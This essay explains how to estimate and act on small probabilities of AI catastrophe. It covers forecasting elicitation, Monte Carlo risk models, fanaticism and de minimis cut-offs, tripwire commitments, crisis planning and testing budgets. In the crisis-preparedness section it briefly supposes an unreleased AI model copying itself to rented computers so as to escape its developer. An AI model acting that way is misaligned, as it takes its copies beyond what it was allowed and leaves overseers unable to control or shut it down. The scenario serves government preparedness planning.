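The way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. In a survey of the public connected with FRI's tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage (for example, one in 100 million instead of 1%). The result came up in the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, where an employee of the institute wrote that its size had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another commenter suspected that examples of very unlikely events, rather than the odds format, had lowered the estimates.

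Morris (2023), writing with FRI in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overestimate its chance once someone asks them to think about it. Asking people for a forecast can therefore change the belief that the forecast is meant to measure.

Some overestimation of very small probabilities comes from the scale itself. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an end-of-scale effect, in which errors near 0 or 1 tend to go towards the middle. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points, but too high by almost 100. Suppose nine people say 0.1% and one says 5%. Their average is 0.59%, nearly six times what nine of them said. The median is still 0.1%, which helps if the tenth person was careless but misleads if that person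 knew something the others didn't.

This general tendency to overestimate rare events is compatible with the low forecasts for AI, because people can overestimate small chances on average and still underestimate them in a field that is changing faster than they realise. Lowering a forecast in such a field to correct for the average tendency could make it less accurate.

Morris described several ways to study the problem. Researchers could check whether forecasters contradict themselves. For example, someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance of happening next year and the same chance of happening in the next decade is probably being inconsistent. Researchers could also use simulated worlds where the true probability is known, or ask forecasters whether an event is more or less likely than a familiar one, such as death by lightning. One aim was to learn whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from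 0.000001%, a thousandfold difference. A year later, Karger still said of his field that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### Expert judgement in quantitative risk models

Forecasters can avoid asking for tiny probabilities by splitting the event into steps, as in the milestone method, and asking experts for the chance of each. These chances may be large enough to fall within the range where researchers have tested people's judgement. However, multiplying the answers also multiplies their errors. If experts overestimate the chance of each of five steps by a factor of two, the result will be 32 times too high.

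Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this approach to estimate how much harm AI might add to an existing danger, with cyberattacks as their main example. They multiply the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. They first estimate these numbers for attacks made without AI. Experts then judge how each number would change if a model reached a given score on a test.

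For example, suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, and an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%. One attempt in 100 succeeds, so there are ten successes a year. If each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If a model's test score leads experts to raise their estimate for the second step from 20% to 40%, the expected damage doubles.

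The experts give a most likely value and a range for each number, discuss their reasons and revise their answers. A computer then picks a random value for every factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This *Monte Carlo simulation* produces a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. Few people know both AI and the particular danger well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

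The result depends on whether the experts' errors are linked. Suppose the experts think each of three steps is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of being passed. If the three uncertainties are independent, the average chance of passing all three steps is about 1 in 6,000. If the chances are either all 1% or all 10%, it is about 1 in 2,000. A simulation that draws each value separately would miss this threefold difference. It would also miss any route to the harm that the model leaves out, and running it more times would not reduce the chance that the argument is flawed.

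Some models require less precision. Murray and colleagues describe one by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. It sorts the likelihood into broad bands instead of exact figures. These bands suit estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but they are too broad to show whether a precaution has halved the risk.

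Other studies ask experts directly for the probability of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For dangerous capabilities, their average estimate was 21.5%.

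The experts' probabilities add up to an average of more than two catastrophes in five years, with eighteen risks at 10% or more and another six at 5% or more, although a single event could count under several headings. That many is possible, but the experts may also have found it hard to give any risk a probability close to zero. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

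There is little data for checking any of these models, because few recorded harms have a clear link to AI. Cyberattacks are the most promising case, since they happen every year and people record many of the losses. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage tenfold and the losses barely change, its builders can look for the estimate that was wrong.

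## Acting on a small and uncertain probability

Developers and governments often have to decide whether to take a precaution before anyone can check the estimated probability of the harm. They usually start by comparing the cost of the precaution with the harm it would prevent on average.

### The expected-loss rule

If a harm would cost $L$ and a precaution lowers its probability by $\Delta p$, the precaution prevents an average loss of $\Delta p \times L$. It is worth its cost $C$ if

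$$\Delta p \times L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A \$10 million precaution against a \$100 billion harm pays if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than 1 in 10,000. If the precaution works only half the time, the initial probability must be more than 1 in 5,000.

The cost of a precaution includes whatever people give up because of it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) counts delays and restrictions on AI's beneficial uses, which he says could be significant. If the \$10 million precaution also delays a product, and the delay costs its users \$90 million, the precaution has to lower the probability by more than 1 in 1,000 to be worth taking.

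Now suppose a forecaster's best guess is that the precaution lowers the probability by 1 in 100,000. The precaution would then save \$1 million on average, a tenth of its cost. But her guess could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, so the true figure might be as low as 1 in 10 million or as high as 1 in 1,000. The table shows how the average saving depends on how likely she thinks each figure is.

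| Credence in 1 in 10 million | Credence in 1 in 100,000 | Credence in 1 in 1,000 | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | \$1 million |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | \$5.9 million |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | \$10.8 million |
| One third | One third | One third | \$34 million |

The precaution becomes worthwhile once she gives the highest figure just over a 9% chance of being right. If her guess is 100 times too low, the precaution saves \$99 million more than she thought. If it is 100 times too high, the precaution saves only about \$1 million less, so this kind of uncertainty raises the average saving. Anyone who wants a precaution can easily use such uncertainty to justify it, so the forecaster should have a specific reason for taking the highest figure seriously.

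### When tiny probabilities take over

The rule applies to any probability, however small, which leads to a problem called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for \$10 and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic. Someone who gives him a one-in-a-trillion chance of telling the truth would expect to save 1,000 lives on average by paying. If she finds the promise less believable than that, the stranger can name a larger number of lives.

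*Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large gain is better than any modest certain gain. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also applies it to disasters, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett) points out that a fanatic would prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good. Since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is out of reach, a fanatic might spend her whole life pursuing it.

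Fanaticism is hard to avoid. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% relative cut in the probability that the ticket works. Each trade looks excellent. The person accepts 50,000 trades and dies that night, with a ticket that promised $10^{50{,}000}$ years but had less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working.

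Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to act on small probabilities has at least one of three unwelcome consequences. It may imply that we should give up a sure good for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. It may imply that, at some point, no increase in the prize justifies a slight drop in the probability of winning it. Or it may imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

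### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Someone who followed this rule would give the mugger nothing. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discusses proposed cut-offs of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in a trillion.

Their main objection is that ignored risks add up. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk of death below 1 in a million per person. It could let a company expose 10 million people to a chemical that gives each a 1 in 2 million chance of dying, although the chemical would kill five people on average. The regulator could instead apply the cut-off to the whole population, but it would then have to consider every other risk those people face, now and in future, and the cut-off would no longer save it any work.

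Whether a cut-off excludes a risk also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI system will disable one of 200 equally vulnerable power grids, an analyst with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would count that risk. If the analyst lists the grids separately, each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being disabled, and the analyst would ignore all of them. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery with so many equally likely outcomes that every one of them falls below the cut-off. Only the worst outcome loses money, and it loses just a dollar, but someone who ignored every unlikely outcome would have no reason to play.

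Beckstead and Thomas consider a way of ignoring small probabilities that ranks all outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a fixed share of the probability at each end, using those outcomes only to break ties. This avoids the problem that splitting an event into less likely parts can change whether it is ignored, because the parts stay close together in the ranking. But if the cut-off is 1 in 10,000 and human extinction has a chance of 1 in 20,000, extinction counts for hardly more than a far smaller disaster would. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith ignores possibilities because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. But it is hard to judge what is normal for an ability no system has yet shown.

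Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes between rounding down known chances and rounding down credences that reflect uncertainty about the world. The difference matters for AI because many attempts can make success likely even when the chance per attempt is tiny, but they can't do so when the credence that the ability is possible is itself tiny. Rounding down the credence is therefore more defensible, but someone still has to choose the threshold below which to round down.

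Defenders of expected value argue that every alternative is worse. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise, which is clearly an improvement. They repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every change was an improvement, but a theory on which no gain can make up for a slight drop in probability may imply that the final raffle is no better than the first.

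*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism can make today's choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. This happens, for example, if the world's total value has an upper limit. The more happy lives there were in the past, the closer the world is to the limit, and the less it matters whether anyone saves lives now.

These arguments make a strict cut-off hard to defend in principle, but accepting them doesn't require paying the mugger. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney favours a middle position in which a reasonable person need not have either fanatical or anti-fanatical preferences.

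### Where the dispute begins to matter for AI

Most estimates of the overall risk from AI are far above the proposed cut-offs. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk this century at 0.1%, which is ten times the highest cut-off above. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* likewise reports her view that discounting tiny probabilities blocks Pascal's mugging without making existential risks negligible.

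The probabilities are much smaller for single scenarios and single precautions. If a risk is 0.1% and a precaution removes a thousandth of it, the precaution lowers the probability of harm by 1 in a million. A \$10 million precaution is then worth its cost only if the harm exceeds \$10 trillion. If the reduction is 1 in 10 million, the harm has to exceed \$100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

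For economic damage, the expected-loss rule stops recommending a \$10 million precaution once the precaution changes the probability by less than about 1 in 10 million. A cut-off set above that level would rule out some precautions that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports. Below it, the case for spending \$10 million depends on stakes such as human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives counted as \$10 million, the precaution would be worth its price for a change as small as about 1 in 8 billion, and counting future generations would lower the limit further. The dispute about fanaticism begins to matter below 1 in 10 million, where an estimate is also most likely to reflect errors in the argument behind it.

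### Official cut-offs

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment uses cut-offs to exclude emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. The time limit appears to have been extended for some risks. A UK Covid-19 Inquiry document (2024) gives two years as the general rule, but the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious attacks. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* also describes the longer period as a change.

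People can imagine endless disasters, and a probability cut-off keeps the list short enough for officials to plan for everything on it. But the cut-off ignores how bad each disaster would be. At 1 in 100,000 per year, a \$100 billion harm has an expected loss of \$1 million a year, and a \$10 trillion harm has one of \$100 million a year. A cut-off that excludes both may be sensible for the smaller harm but would be expensive for the larger one.

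A novel AI risk may also have no reliable estimate to compare with the cut-off. If officials put its likelihood at 1 in a million per year but could be wrong by a factor of 100, the true figure might be on either side of the cut-off. The time limit also causes problems when preparation is slow. If officials list an attack two years before they expect it, but data centres secure enough to withstand it take six years to build, the warning comes four years too late.

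### Commitments triggered by a warning sign

Another approach is to decide in advance what evidence would justify an expensive precaution. Karnofsky proposes if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay the model if necessary. He calls the triggering capability a *tripwire*. One of his six examples is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction.

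Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and that carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than \$100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than \$10 billion. The capabilities should also require protections that are hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems at all plausible.

Tripwires are appealing because they don't require anyone to predict when the capability will arrive. But they work only if a test detects the capability in time and the developer acts on the result.

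By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, the companies' thresholds differ substantially and outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, also makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures, so the commitment may fail when competition is strongest.

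False alarms can make a tripwire too expensive even if everyone obeys it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and a test catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the harmless models. That is about 50 false alarms, or about 85% of the total. If each alarm causes a delay that costs \$1 billion, and each correct alarm prevents \$10 billion of harm on average, the delays cost \$59 billion and prevent \$90 billion of harm, so the tripwire is worth having even though most of its alarms are false. But if the test flagged 10% of the harmless models, the delays would cost \$108 billion, more than the harm they prevent.

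A second test can reduce this cost. Karnofsky suggests pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test of the capability that is practical to run. For example, a model could guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A developer could save this test for models that pass the cheaper ones. If it cost \$10 million, it would pay for itself by preventing one unnecessary \$1 billion delay in every hundred alarms, as long as it hardly ever cleared a dangerous model.

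### Preparing without ranking the threats

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments prepare for many possible crises without first estimating how likely each one is. In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down, even if they disagree about whether such an escape will happen.

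The method compares a list of government responses with varied scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each response and scenario, assessors judge whether the response would apply, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. A government can then look for *no-regret* measures, which help in many scenarios without doing serious harm.

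In a pilot that covered 13 of 65 possible responses, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The ranking changed when only responses that could stop a crisis counted. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while restricting the use of AI systems qualified in 32%. A measure that is useful in nearly every crisis may not be enough to stop any particular one. The results are tentative because the researchers rated the responses themselves and no response had more than two ratings.

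Without probabilities, the method's results depend on how many scenarios of each kind are in the set. If a set contains ten cyberattacks and five biological attacks, a response that helps only against cyberattacks will look twice as useful as one that helps only against biological attacks, even if biological attacks are likelier. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that 12 of 15 scenarios in an earlier US planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of responses. Weighting scenarios by likelihood would require the forecasts the method is meant to avoid. The method also doesn't determine how much a government should spend or when.

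General preparation is a good first step when it is cheap. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes national stockpiles and expert response teams that are available in any emergency. Appointing a lead agency for each type of AI crisis would cost little and would be useful even if most of the scenarios never happened. Deciding whether to fund a more expensive measure that works against only one threat requires some estimate of how likely that threat is.

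### Dividing a testing budget

Testing poses a smaller version of the same problem, because effort spent testing for likely capabilities can't be spent testing for unlikely but more harmful ones. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this choice by placing dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity. They assume that AI systems move up the scale as they improve, so the most severe capabilities are the least likely to exist now.

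Let $r(u)$ be the sensitivity of the tests at severity $u$. If a model has reached level $y$, the chance that the tests have missed its crossing of a danger threshold $y^*$ is

$$e^{-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du}$$

In one of their examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a constant sensitivity of about 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is 8%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built tests for more severe capabilities, the chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold is also raised into the range that the tests barely cover, the chance exceeds 80%.

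Moving all the effort above the threshold creates a different problem. The next table shows this by applying the formula to three ways of distributing the same total effort (an average sensitivity of 0.5). An early warning here means detecting a capability between levels 3 and 5 by the time the model reaches level 5.

| Where the testing goes | Chance of an early warning | Chance of missing the crossing by level 6 | Chance of missing it by level 10 |
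|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole scale | 63% | 61% | 8% |
| Only below the threshold | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Only above the threshold | 0% | 37% | 0.7% |

Bova and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests for capabilities close to those of current systems with tests for more severe ones. They also warn that a developer who starts late will have to spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

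The model leaves out the size of the harm, but the expected-loss rule can supply it. Suppose one capability has a 30% chance of existing and would cause \$100 million of damage if nobody detected it, while another has a 0.1% chance and would cause \$100 billion. Their expected losses are \$30 million and \$100 million. If $k$ units of testing leave a chance of $e^{-k}$ of missing a capability, a developer with four units should divide them so that one more unit would prevent the same loss in either place:

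$$30\,e^{-k_1} = 100\,e^{-k_2}, \quad \text{so} \quad k_2-k_1 = \ln\frac{100}{30} \approx 1.2$$

The likely capability gets 1.4 units and the unlikely one gets 2.6. This split leaves an expected loss of about \$15 million, compared with \$18 million for an even split and \$32 million if the developer tests only for the unlikely capability. The first few tests for any capability are the most valuable, so the likely one should still get about a third of the effort.

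Real budgets are harder to divide. Bova and colleagues say that test sensitivities are difficult to work out from published evaluations. Their model also assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that the outcomes of different tests are independent, although poor elicitation could make an AI model fail all of them.

### When another test is worth its cost

A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what someone does. The forecaster in the earlier example thinks the \$10 million precaution is equally likely to lower the probability by 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. If she buys it without further evidence, she gains \$24 million on average. A perfect test would let her buy the precaution only when the reduction is 1 in 1,000, which would raise her average gain to \$30 million. She should pay no more than about \$6 million for the test, and less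 if it could be wrong. If she were already sure that the reduction was 1 in 100,000, the test would be worth nothing to her.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that if two evaluations provide practically the same information, only the less burdensome one is necessary. It also warns that no single number measures how informative an evaluation is. A short quiz and a long agent task might give equally precise scores but reveal very different things about a model.

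Testers can also save money by stopping when further attempts would add little. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software that ends testing when the estimated success rate is precise enough. In nine trials, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts. The resulting scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare. If the measured success rate is below 1%, the software treats its uncertainty as five times larger and tests for longer. Even so, it could stop after a few hundred failures in a row, which is too few to reveal a capability that works once in 10,000 attempts. Pilditch suggests moving the effort saved on well-understood tasks to rare events and to tasks at the limit of what a model can do.
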